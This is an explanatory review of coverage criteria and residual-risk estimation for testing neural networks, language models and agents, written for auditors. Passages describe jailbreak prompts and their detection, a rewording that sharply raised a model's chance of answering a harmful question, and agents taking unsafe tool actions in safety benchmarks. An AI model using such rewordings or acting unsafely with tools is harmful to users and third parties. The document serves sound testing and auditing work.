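Neuron coverage hardly changed with the errors from CW. Boundary coverage gave opposite results for CW and FGSM, probably because FGSM is more likely to push neurons outside their training range. A researcher who used only FGSM could have concluded that boundary coverage is a good guide to errors.

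The result for k-multisection coverage was strongly negative because the errors tended to push neurons towards the ends of their ranges. As the share of errors grew, more inputs fell into the same few sections and fewer fell into the others, so total coverage went down.

Surprise coverage worked for both attacks. Testers can set an upper limit on surprise to exclude irrelevant inputs, such as a photograph of an apple in a test of a traffic-sign classifier, but when the researchers lowered this limit for one network, the correlation between coverage and errors fell steadily. The most surprising inputs include both irrelevant images and real failures, and nobody has published a rule for choosing a limit that separates them.

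The later study was more positive about coverage because it also measured diversity. The researchers kept suite size and the share of errors constant, but varied how many of the network's classes the suites contained. Across six image networks and four attacks, the correlation between neuron coverage and the number of classes ranged from 0.65 to 1.00. Top-k coverage did about as well, while surprise coverage showed no consistent relationship. These correlations look stronger than they would for individual suites, because the researchers used only the median coverage at each of ten levels of diversity.

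They also found that neuron coverage and some related criteria do correlate with errors if all the inputs come from a tenth of the classes. This may be the same effect. Suppose that every image in a suite shows a cat. A cat that the network mistakes for a truck probably activates some neurons that respond to trucks, which correctly classified cats would leave inactive. Coverage would then rise because the network responds as if the suite contained more classes. If the suite already contained trucks, the mistake would add little coverage.

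### A defence of coverage and a better criterion

Yuan and colleagues, who introduced NLC in 2023, thought that earlier criteria had failed because they were too crude. A threshold reduces a neuron's output to on or off, and most criteria treat neurons separately even though neurons work together. Yuan and colleagues listed eight requirements for a good criterion, such as using the exact outputs, taking account of how neurons vary together, and having no settings for the tester to choose. NLC, which adds up the covariances between neurons, was the only criterion to meet all eight.

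Criteria use different scales, so an NLC of 0.7 and a neuron coverage of 0.5 cannot be compared directly. Yuan and colleagues therefore ranked several suites in advance and checked which criteria gave the same order. Their diversity ranking, from best to worst, was:

1. 10,000 real images
2. 100,000 copies of 100 images, with random noise added
3. 10,000 copies of 100 images, with random noise added.

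For faults, the ranking was:

1. adversarial examples
2. the 10,000 real images
3. 1,000 images with changes like those in adversarial examples, but which the network still labels as before.

Many criteria ranked the adversarial examples above the real images. Only NLC also ranked the harmless altered images last. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the other criteria had reacted to the unusual changes rather than to the errors. This supports the distinction between the second claim and the third, regardless of how good NLC is. Yuan and colleagues also found that NLC was better than other criteria at guiding a tool that generates tests, in an experiment that Kim and colleagues consider properly designed.

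### How NLC can fall when tests are added

Kim and colleagues argue that NLC does not qualify as a coverage criterion. Their simplest example has a single neuron, for which NLC is the variance of its outputs. Suppose two tests give outputs of +10 and −10. The average is 0, so the variance is

(10² + 10²) / 2 = 100

The tester now adds two tests with outputs of +5 and −5. The variance becomes

(10² + 10² + 5² + 5²) / 4 = 62.5

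The larger suite contains everything that the smaller one did, but its score is lower.

Yuan and colleagues had proposed fixing this by ignoring any test that would lower the score. The score for the same four tests then depends on their order. If ±10 come first, the tool ignores ±5 and the score stays at 100. If ±5 come first, the score is 25, and adding ±10 raises it to 62.5.

The effect persists on real data, though it is smaller. Kim and colleagues calculated NLC for three networks and two sets of photographs, shuffling the images 20 times in each case. For the simpler photographs, the lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest. For the more complex ones, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%. Two testers could therefore run the same suite on the same network in different orders and report scores that differ by a tenth.

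NLC also hides much of what it is supposed to measure. Consider two layers of three neurons whose covariances are:

| | Variance of each neuron | Neurons 1 and 2 | Neurons 2 and 3 | Neurons 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Neuron 2 varies with both of its neighbours in layer A and with neither in layer B. Both layers have the same NLC because the nine entries in each covariance matrix sum to 16. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant instead, which is 56 for layer A and 48 for layer B, but they accept that this would not solve the other problems.

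Adding up the layers is also a problem because some layers have much larger outputs than others. In every network tested, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total score. A tester could vary the behaviour of all the other layers and hardly change the total.

### Doubts about the rankings

Kim and colleagues also object to the way Yuan and colleagues compared criteria. A suite can be diverse but consist mostly of rare cases, and a suite full of adversarial examples can find many errors while leaving ordinary behaviour untested. It isn't obvious that either suite should have high coverage. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a bug usually covers less code than a large suite that triggers none.

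The test of the fault ranking used 101 mutants of a network, made by inserting mistakes into its design or training. The real images exposed 44 mutants, and the harmless altered images exposed 46. The altered images had kept their labels on the original network, but the changes had moved them closer to the point where the label would flip, so they were sensitive to small differences between networks.

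The result shows that altered images with unchanged labels do not always make a weak suite. But a difference of two mutants is too small to show that they make the better one. Kim and colleagues also appear to have altered the full set of test images, whereas Yuan and colleagues used only 1,000.

The diversity ranking is doubtful for a similar reason. Noisy copies of one image look nearly the same to a person but can produce different responses in a network. Kim and colleagues compared the spread of neuron outputs for noisy copies with the spread for all the real images. The two spreads were very close when the copies came from 100 randomly chosen images, but the difference between them was almost 200 times as large when all 100 images came from one cluster of similar images. Whether the copies are less diverse depends on the starting images and on how the tester measures diversity.

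### Jailbreaks and ordinary prompts

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, took the debate to language models. They used four open models with between 125 million and 27 billion parameters. Each test began with 1,500 ordinary prompts, to which they added 500 prompts of another kind. The following table shows how much neuron coverage grew, relative to its starting value and averaged over the four models:

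| Added prompts | Attention layers | Ordinary layers |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of the ordinary prompts | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| Plain harmful requests | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 15.2% | 3.0% |

The paraphrases are a weak comparison, since they repeat questions already in the suite. A fairer test replaces 500 of the ordinary prompts with jailbreaks, which keeps the suite the same size. This raised neuron coverage by an average of 10.7% in the attention layers but lowered it by 0.5% in the ordinary layers. The jailbreaks did activate different neurons, but whether they raise coverage depends on which layers the tester measures.

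Neuron coverage also depends on the threshold. Zhou and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each model, from 0.1 to 50, because typical outputs differ so much between models.

The difference is large enough to help recognize jailbreaks. Zhou and colleagues counted the active neurons in each attention layer and trained a small classifier on the counts from 2,500 ordinary prompts and 2,500 jailbreaks. The classifier was right 93.61% of the time on average across three models and six sets of prompts. Its weakest results were on Pythia-12B, where it flagged 18% of one set of ordinary questions as jailbreaks and missed 23% of the jailbreaks that end in a machine-generated string of characters, a type excluded from its training data.

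This is good evidence for the second claim, that coverage detects unusual inputs. It is weaker evidence about failures, because many jailbreaks wrap a harmful request in an elaborate template, such as a role-playing scenario. Jailbreaks also increased coverage in the two of the four models that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues mention the unusual templates as a possible reason. They would have needed to test harmless requests in the same templates to tell whether coverage was detecting failures or only unusual templates.

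The timing supports the same conclusion. In the three larger models, the gap in coverage between jailbreaks and paraphrases was greatest at the end of the prompt and shrank as the model wrote its answer. The failure occurs in the answer, so if coverage detected the failure itself, the gap should not shrink there.

The classifier also differs from a coverage score in that it needs examples of jailbreaks to learn from, as the score in NeuronFuzz does, and it classifies one prompt at a time. An auditor could not use it to find out whether a test suite is missing some other kind of dangerous prompt.

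### Errors compared with harmless noise

Ren and colleagues included a control to separate the effect of errors on coverage from the effect of unusual inputs. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each. One version contained a harmless change, such as "Htow" for "How", and the model still labelled it correctly. The other contained a similar change that made the model give a wrong label, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". If coverage responds to errors, the second version should raise it more than the first.

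Errors added slightly more coverage than harmless changes did, by an average of 0.32% across three types of model and eleven settings of the criteria. (Another passage of the paper gives 0.28%.) For example, in models that generate text from left to right, harmless changes raised strong neuron activation coverage by 21.8 percentage points, and errors by 22.6. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from the altered spelling or wording rather than the wrong answer.

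The difference was sometimes larger. For the same models, neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 rose by 4.1 points with errors and 1.9 points with harmless changes. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so the criteria seem to contain some information about errors. But an auditor who sees coverage rise cannot tell which kind of input caused it.

The results for diversity were much better. Ren and colleagues first compared real texts with suites made of slightly altered copies of a small sample. Coverage ranked the suites in the expected order in 26 of 33 configurations for classification and 18 of 22 for translation and summarization. A second test compared suites from a single class with suites from two classes, and coverage gave the expected order in 30 of 33 configurations.

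The first test follows the design of Yuan and colleagues, so the objection about noisy copies applies here too. The second is easier to accept because a suite with two classes clearly contains something that a suite with one class lacks. Most failures had understandable causes. With a low threshold, neuron coverage was already at or near 100% for some models, so more varied texts could not raise it. NLC was the least reliable criterion in the first test, giving the expected order in only three of six classification configurations. This count includes the repaired version that depends on the order of the tests.

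### Whether coverage guidance finds more errors

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a fuzzer. It started from 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 new ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. If a new text raised coverage, the fuzzer kept it for further changes. The results for classification were:

| Guidance | Texts that the model got wrong |
|---|---|
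| None | 1,589 of 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The combination raised the share of errors from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. The paper's abstract also gives 4.56%, but its introduction gives 3.35%, which matches none of these results. Neuron coverage alone produced only 15 more errors among 10,000 texts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

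The combined gain is the best evidence in these studies that coverage can help find failures in language models, but it has the same weakness as the comparison between TensorFuzz and random search. The guided fuzzer could build on its earlier changes, while Ren and colleagues describe the random version as changing the initial texts.

This would also explain why neuron coverage helped so little. A criterion already close to its maximum seldom rises, so the fuzzer keeps few new texts to build on. Boundary coverage has more room to rise.

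Repeated changes can also alter the meaning of a text. A positive film review might no longer be positive after several rounds of synonym replacement, so some of the counted errors may not be real.

### Are adversarial examples a fair stand-in for faults?

Nearly all of these studies use adversarial examples to represent faults, partly because researchers can produce thousands of them without new labels. Adversarial examples are also the failures that matter for a system that attackers will target, such as a spam filter. Jailbreaks are likewise a reasonable stand-in for misuse of a chatbot, because people write them to misuse it.

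Errors found by an attack are a poor substitute for the failures that occur in ordinary use. An attack can find errors close to very many ordinary images, so the number of errors in a suite depends heavily on the attack's strength and is a weak measure of how well the original images were chosen. In about 23% of Harel-Canada and colleagues' suites, the attack had succeeded on every image.

Different attacks also change a network's neuron activations in different ways, as the opposite results for boundary coverage showed. A coverage criterion may therefore reflect the attack used to produce the errors. An ordinary misclassified photograph, such as one of a cat in poor light, might not produce any of these activation patterns.

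Kim and colleagues add that developers use the word "fault" more broadly, to include mistakes in the code that defines a network and badly chosen training settings. Such a fault may affect many ordinary inputs without making any of them unusual for the network. Coverage could be better or worse at exposing these faults than the experiments with adversarial examples suggest.

The way researchers count errors creates a further problem for the third claim. Most studies that judge existing suites test whether coverage is higher when a suite contains more known errors. An auditor, however, has a suite that has produced few errors or none, and wants to know whether its coverage is a reason to expect few failures elsewhere. A coverage criterion could respond strongly to known errors without providing any evidence about failures outside the suite.

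To test this directly, researchers could first choose a set of faults without looking at coverage. They could then draw many suites from ordinary inputs, all with the same size and mix of classes, and check whether those with higher coverage expose more of the faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes did much the same for Java programs. Kim and colleagues recommend judging criteria by real or deliberately inserted faults, but note that neural networks still lack a comprehensive collection of real ones. Their own experiment with 101 mutants compared only two suites, too few to show whether coverage predicts fault detection.

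## What can an auditor of a language model or agent cover instead of neurons?

An auditor can cover combinations of input conditions, features learned from the model's internal activity, branches in the program around an agent, or written instructions the agent should follow. Studies of these alternatives have found large untested areas, and some have found real failures there. None has shown that a language model or agent with higher coverage has fewer undiscovered failures.

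Three questions help to compare the options:

- Is the list of things to cover finite and known?
- Does each item on the list have a meaning?
- Does it matter if the tests miss one?

Lines of code form a finite list, each line has a clear meaning, and a tester can say what a test misses if a line never runs. Neurons also form a finite list, but most have no clear meaning, and nobody can say what a test misses if one stays inactive.

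### Combinations of input conditions

Suppose an auditor describes each prompt by ten factors, such as its language, its topic and the user's profession, and each factor has four possible values. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of values. Combinatorial testing, or t-way testing, covers every combination of values for any t factors, rather than for all ten. For t = 2, the ten factors form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, each with 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so the auditor has to cover 45 × 16 = 720 value pairs.

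A single test covers 45 of these value pairs, one for each pair of factors. The auditor therefore needs at least 720 / 45 = 16 tests, and a few dozen are enough. For t = 3, there are 7,680 value triples, which take at least 64 tests to cover.

This method assumes that most failures depend on only a few factors, as *TestifAI* (2026) notes. Good evidence supports that assumption for ordinary software. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses of fault reports in which testing all pairs of factors could reveal over 70% of faults, and testing all triples about 90%. A similar study found that testing combinations of six factors was enough to reveal nearly all faults.

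Qin and colleagues also examined whether coverage predicts how many faults a test suite finds. They generated almost 300,000 suites for eight programs, including the Linux kernel. Coverage of triples was the most useful version of the basic measure. It explained 59% of the variation in faults found on average, with a range from 0% to 95% depending on the program and how many of its settings the tests varied.

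These results probably overstate the link. The suites had between 2 and 50 tests, so some of the link may reflect their size. For three of the programs, a fault counted as found whenever a test contained the combination of settings that causes it, so part of the link was automatic.

Language models can fail on combinations too. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) asked four models 1,500 questions about photographs. They changed each photograph in five ways, such as blurring it, and each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each change had four strengths, so each original pair gave 20 altered photographs, 20 altered questions and 400 combinations. In one case, a model correctly answered "Black" when only the photograph was slightly blurred or only the question contained a few confused letters, but answered "Brown" when both were changed.

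For the two Qwen models in the study, 26% to 29% of the questions that passed every test with a single change failed at least one combination. The failures were thinly spread, with fewer than 0.6% of all the combined tests on these questions failing. Testing every pair was not a good way to find them. Wan and Wang compared how many of the affected questions different methods identified within 25 tests per question:

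| Order of tests | Affected questions found |
|---|---|
| Covering all pairs | 53–57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65–68% |
| Combinations that most often caused failures in other models | about 80% |

The meaning of "all pairs" also depends on how the auditor defines the factors. In this comparison, the type of each change and its strength were separate factors, so 25 tests covered every pair. Blur and confused letters appeared together in only one test, at one of 16 combinations of strengths. Four of the 16 made the "Brown" question fail, so the suite had roughly a one-in-four chance of including one of them. If each altered photograph and each altered question counts as a separate value, covering all pairs takes all 400 tests.

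Guo and colleagues describe two other ways to choose the factors for image networks. One tool covers combinations of labels, such as a dog and a car without a person, and checks whether the classifier recognizes everything in the picture. Another divides a latent space, a compressed numerical description of images, into regions and covers combinations of them. These regions may not have an obvious meaning, as the label combinations do.

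The suite can miss failures that depend on a factor the auditor did not list. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt mentions a particular year, and the year is not one of the ten factors, the suite can cover all 720 value pairs without triggering the failure.

### Features learned from the model

An auditor with access to a model's internals can avoid choosing the factors by hand and try to cover the concepts the model uses. Individual neurons are poorly suited to this because one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, use a version that works like this:

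1. Record. The language model processes a large collection of texts, and the researchers record the list of numbers, x, that one of its layers produces for each token.
2. Encode. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list of features, z = ReLU(xW), where W is a table of weights.
3. Decode. It uses the same weights to turn the features back into a copy of the original numbers, x̂ = zWᵀ.
4. Train. Training adjusts W to minimize (squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the features). The first term makes the copy accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero.
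5. Describe. Another language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and summarizes what they have in common.

One feature in the study responded to questions about robbery and burglary, and another to requests for help with cheating on exams. A third responded only to the word "According".

Li and colleagues use the features to measure how varied a dataset is:

feature activation coverage = (relevant features that the dataset activates) / (relevant features that a large reference collection activates)

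A language model labels each feature as relevant to the task or not. If the reference collection activates 200 relevant features and the dataset activates 150 of them, coverage is 75%. The dataset is missing the other 50, and Li and colleagues had a language model write new examples to activate such missing features.

They then trained models on the resulting datasets. For detecting toxic requests, coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with the trained model's performance. Performance also rose with coverage when the number of new examples was fixed at 200, so dataset size does not explain the result. The experiment shows that models learn more from training datasets with more relevant features, but it does not show that test suites with more features find more failures.

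The denominator is a bigger problem for an audit, because it includes a feature only if the autoencoder has learned it, the language model classifies it as relevant, and the reference collection activates it. A suite could therefore reach 100% coverage without testing for a type of misbehaviour whose feature fails any of these conditions. Li and colleagues also caution that features from a single layer may be insufficient for complex reasoning, which can depend on several layers.

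The list of features can also change when researchers retrain the autoencoder. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on different amounts of data from the same language model and matched their features one to one with those of an autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. For one design, 2.2% of the pairs were closely aligned after training on 5 million tokens, and 28.9% after 50 million. For another, 47.3% were closely aligned after 50 million. Yet the autoencoders trained on 50 million tokens preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as those trained on 500 million.

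Two auditors with similarly accurate autoencoders could therefore report different coverage for the same tests and identify different gaps. They could also choose different numbers of features, as Ghosh and colleagues did when they used both 16,384 and 65,536. The instability may matter less than these figures suggest. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study that compared autoencoders with different random starting values. It found that the unstable features carried little information and fell into groups that reappeared across autoencoders. Such groups might be a better unit of coverage than individual features.

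### Branches in the program around an agent

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running commands or sending emails. The program around the model, called the harness, carries out these actions and returns the results. Unlike a neural network, it has ordinary branches, many of which depend on what the model writes:

```
reply = model(conversation)
if reply.tool is None:       finish(reply.text)
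elif reply.tool in allowed:  run(reply.tool)
else:                        ask_user(reply.tool)
```

These branches do well on all three questions. They form a finite list, each has a purpose, and leaving one untested can hide a serious bug. For example, if the programmer got the second condition wrong, the agent might run a forbidden command without asking.

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how well developers test this code in ten popular open-source agents. The researchers traced which parts of each harness depend on the model's output. On average, the developers' tests ran 44% of the lines in these parts and caught 34% of the errors that the researchers deliberately inserted. The share of errors caught ranged from less than 4% for the worst-tested agent to 71% for the best.

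The researchers also took a random sample of 700 conditions and checked which of their possible outcomes the tests had exercised:

| Purpose of the condition | Sampled | Fully covered | Partly covered | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration (controlling the agent's workflow) | 98 | 14 | 22 | 62 |
| Handling tool calls | 165 | 63 | 38 | 64 |
| All purposes | 700 | 179 | 172 | 349 |

Xiong and colleagues suggest that tool calls are easier to test because they follow a fixed format. Orchestration often depends on what happened earlier in the run, so a test has to recreate a realistic history.

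They also built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for this code. The tool gives the model guidance on how the parts of the harness interact, so that the tests use valid inputs. It found 122 bugs in the agents, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 of those by the time the paper was submitted. In one case, an agent that browses the web failed to remove secrets such as passwords from its saved history if they were in a list inside another list.

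These bugs show that the developers' tests had missed real failures, but not that low coverage predicts where failures are. The researchers would have had to compare the number of bugs in well-covered and poorly covered code to show that. Another of their experiments suggests that reaching the right code is only part of the task. They gave several tools the locations of 250 past bugs that the developers' tests had missed. HarnessTester exposed 43, a version without the guidance exposed 15, and the best existing tools exposed two.

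An auditor also learns little about the model from harness coverage. The developers' tests usually replace the model with scripted replies, so they check what the harness does if the model requests a forbidden command, but not whether the model will request one.

An auditor could cover an agent's behaviour as a whole by looking at its trajectory, the sequence of its reasoning steps, tool calls and results. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends this, but notes that there is no widely accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a five-part score that covers tools, decision paths, states, boundary cases and models. The list of tools is short, but covering paths brings back path explosion, since an agent with ten tools can make ten calls in 10¹⁰ different sequences.

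### Written instructions

An auditor can cover an agent's instructions, which make a shorter list than its neurons. Many agents use skills, which are reusable documents that explain how to do a kind of work, such as editing spreadsheets. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) turns each skill into a list of constraints, each with a condition and a required behaviour. For example, when the agent adds calculated values to a spreadsheet, it must use Excel formulas.

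A test covers this constraint if the agent adds calculated values to a spreadsheet, whether the agent passes by using formulas or fails by calculating the values elsewhere and pasting them in. If the task never requires calculated values, the test doesn't cover the constraint.

Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the constraints from 202 skills and had people correct the results. The corrected list had 4,283 constraints. They then ran five combinations of agent and model on the 87 tasks of an existing benchmark, three times each. Another language model judged which constraints each run had covered. On a sample of 359 cases, it agreed with people about coverage 89% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 98% of the time.

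The runs covered only 39% to 46% of the constraints on average. Success on the benchmark was a poor guide to coverage:

| Agent and model | Tasks completed | Constraints covered |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 53.3% | 43.6% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 52.9% | 38.7% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.2% | 45.5% |
| OpenHands, GLM 5.1 | 37.6% | 41.6% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.0% | 43.7% |

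The researchers used the failed constraints to rewrite each skill, emphasizing the instructions that the agent had ignored but adding no new ones. They then repeated the failed tasks. On average, 16% of the new attempts succeeded, although some would probably have succeeded on a second try even with the original skills. This shows that failed constraints can help with repairs. The researchers did not write new tasks to cover the uncovered constraints, so the experiment doesn't show whether doing so would reveal more failures.

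An auditor could make a similar list from a developer's rules for how a model should behave. The list would be finite and easy to understand, but its items would differ greatly in importance. Missing a rule about spreadsheet formulas matters much less than missing one about deleting files. The list would also omit anything the author didn't think to write down. For example, if a skill never mentions deleting files, the list won't include a rule against it.

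Some evidence from ordinary programs suggests that covering written text helps to find faults. Tambon and Chenouard (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, study code that language models write from a task description. They measure how much of the description the tests cover and find that this is associated with how many faults the tests detect. Guiding test generation with this measure uncovered over 30% more faults than guiding it with code coverage. These faults were in the generated code, so the result doesn't show that the approach would find misbehaviour in the model itself.

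### Gaps in safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks for agents consist of situations in which an agent might do something harmful with its tools. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, tried to measure what such benchmarks leave out. Their method, SafeAudit, has four steps:

1. Extract rules. A language model turns each benchmark case into a rule that would prevent the unsafe action. The researchers reduce these to a small set that still makes the agent safe on every case in the benchmark.
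2. Generate new cases. A language model lists sequences of tool calls that could go wrong, then writes realistic situations for each sequence.
3. Apply the rules. The researchers add the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and remove the new cases that the agent now handles safely.
4. Count the rest. The uncovered rate is the share of new cases in which the agent still acts unsafely after receiving all the rules.

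The researchers applied this to 12 environments, such as email or online shopping, taking four from each of three benchmarks. They generated 500 new cases for each environment. The uncovered rate averaged 45% for GPT-4o-mini, 30% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 19% for Llama-3.1-8B. For GPT-5, a stronger model tested in five environments, it was between 7% and 13%.

In one of the new cases, the user asked the agent to reply to an invoice and use the payment link in the same email. The agent replied to the right email but took the link from another one, which might have been malicious. SafeAudit therefore points to untested areas and also finds unsafe actions the agent can still take after receiving every rule drawn from the benchmark.

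The uncovered rate is less reliable as a measure of what the benchmark missed. An agent may ignore a rule or fail to apply it to a new situation, and the case then counts as uncovered even if the benchmark contains a similar one. When the researchers compared the remaining unsafe cases with the benchmarks, more than half were new in most environments, but many of the others resembled existing cases. The rate also depends on which language model judges the agent's actions. For GPT-4o-mini with email, it fell from 56% to 46% when the judge was changed.

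SafeAudit has no fixed list of unsafe situations to measure coverage against, and Chen and colleagues accept that the number of possible unsafe interactions is unlimited. In two environments, they measured the uncovered rate as they increased the number of new cases from 10 to 100. The rate rose at first and then levelled off. This could mean the generator had found most of the kinds of failure it could produce, but there might be other kinds it would never produce, however many cases it wrote.

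## What can tests say about behaviour they have not shown?

If many tests reveal no failure, failures are probably rare, as long as the tests resemble real use. But a system that answers billions of questions can still fail thousands of times. Researchers have found ways to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in the tests, using the tests that came closest to failing or activity inside the model. These methods don't work well if somebody has deliberately hidden a behaviour, because ordinary tests may contain no sign of it.

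### No failures in 10,000 tests

Suppose an auditor picks 10,000 prompts at random from those users send, runs the model on each, and finds no failure. If the model fails with probability p, the probability of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of 10,000 tests without a failure is about 1 in 22,000, so the auditor can rule that rate out. For a rate of 3 in 10,000, the chance is 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. In general, if n tests find no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

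At a billion queries, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 300,000 failures. The true number could be zero, but these tests can't show that. To lower the limit to one in a billion, the auditor would need three billion tests without a failure. A billion queries is a realistic number, since people send language models billions a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

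The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that the oracle recognizes every failure. If the oracle misses half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000. If the 10,000 prompts are really 100 prompts, each in 100 slightly different versions, they may provide no more evidence than 100 independent tests, which would raise the limit to about 3 in 100.

### Behaviour seen only once

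The same tests can show how much behaviour they have missed. Suppose the auditor sorts the 10,000 responses into kinds, such as refusals, answers with a warning, and answers in the wrong language, and 12 kinds appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next response will be of a new kind is

(kinds seen exactly once) / (number of tests) = 12 / 10,000 = 0.12%

This method works because any of the 10,000 tests could have been the last one run. Twelve of them produced a kind of response that no other test produced, so 0.12% of the tests would have shown a new kind of response if run last. The next test should be about as likely to show one. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces the method through Alan Turing's work on the Enigma cipher machine.

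*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought the estimate from ecology to fuzzing. An ecologist who catches many insect species only once in a rainforest can expect that many others are still uncaught. In Böhme's version, each test input is an insect, and its path through the program is its species. A path that ends in a crash counts as a separate species. The residual risk, meaning the probability that the next input reveals a new crash, is therefore at most the probability of discovering a new species.

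Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on a program that decodes images, and it never crashed. The estimates for the first day were:

| Time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Chance that the next input takes a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million |

Estimating how many paths are still missing is harder than estimating their combined probability. Böhme used a formula from ecology:

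total = paths found + (paths seen once)² / (2 × paths seen twice)

After 12 hours, the estimate was about 6,370 paths. After 24 hours, it was about 5,200, but the fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week.

An auditor who only wants an upper limit on the failure rate can get a lower one by calculating it directly. Ten thousand tests without a failure give a limit of 0.03%, while the Good-Turing estimate is 0.12% because it also counts harmless new kinds of behaviour. But the Good-Turing estimate shows how often users will see behaviour that nobody has examined.

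The Good-Turing estimate depends on how the auditor sorts the responses. If the only kinds are "answer" and "refusal", neither is likely to appear just once, so the estimate will probably be zero. If every difference in wording makes a new kind, nearly all the responses are unique and the estimate approaches 100%. A fuzzer can sort inputs by path, but there is no equally obvious way to sort a language model's responses. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) develops an estimator with less bias than Good-Turing, but it can't correct for a bad choice of kinds.

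A single test can also run many blocks of code for the first time. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe a program whose hundredth test enters a rarely used part and runs more than 1,000 new blocks. After that test, 1,021 blocks have run exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate divides this number by the 100 tests and gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that ran at least one of these blocks. There are three, so their estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, their method had a median error one-fifth as large as that of the Good-Turing estimate.

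### Searches that adapt and users who change

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the probability of each behaviour stays the same from test to test. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption, because each input it keeps can make the next discovery more likely. The "bad!" crash, for example, becomes far more likely once the fuzzer has kept an input that starts with "bad".

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the usual estimators substantially underestimate the residual risk for greybox fuzzers. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might need to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low. Böhme and colleagues propose estimators that account for how the probabilities change as the fuzzer runs.

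Even a correct estimate covers only the inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its seeds. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the estimate therefore gives assurance only against an attacker who has similar or fewer resources than the tester and a fuzzer no more efficient than the tester's.

Searches for jailbreaks have the same problem. A tool that keeps rewriting its most promising prompts may often find jailbreaks even if ordinary users almost never see the model fail. If the tool finds no jailbreak in 10,000 attempts, the auditor still can't apply the 3/n limit, because the tool did not draw its prompts from real use.

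The way people use a model can also change after the audit. Suppose a model fails on one in 1,000 requests of a certain type, and these make up 0.1% of all requests. The overall failure rate is then one in a million. A sample of 10,000 tests would include only about ten requests of this type, so the model would almost certainly pass every test. If a new product later brings in enough of these requests to make up half the total, the overall failure rate rises to 5 in 10,000, which is above the limit of 3 in 10,000 that the auditor calculated.

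A change of wording may be enough to produce behaviour that tests have not shown. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of 309 harmful questions in 25 ways, without trying to trick the models they were testing. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated chance of about one in eight million of giving a harmful answer. When asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the rewrite most likely to get a harmful answer, the chance was 28%. This case was extreme, but the probability also shifted by several orders of magnitude for other questions.

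### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Repeating a prompt can reveal failures that a single run misses. Angell and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful questions. When the software always picked the most likely token, the model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. With random sampling and 10,000 attempts per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They use it to forecast failures that have not happened yet:

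1. Measure. They estimate the elicitation probability of each prompt in a test set of, say, 1,000 prompts.
2. Select. They keep the ten highest values.
3. Fit. They plot −log(−log p) against log n and draw a straight line through the ten points. Here p is the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds.
4. Extend. They read off the value for a much larger n.

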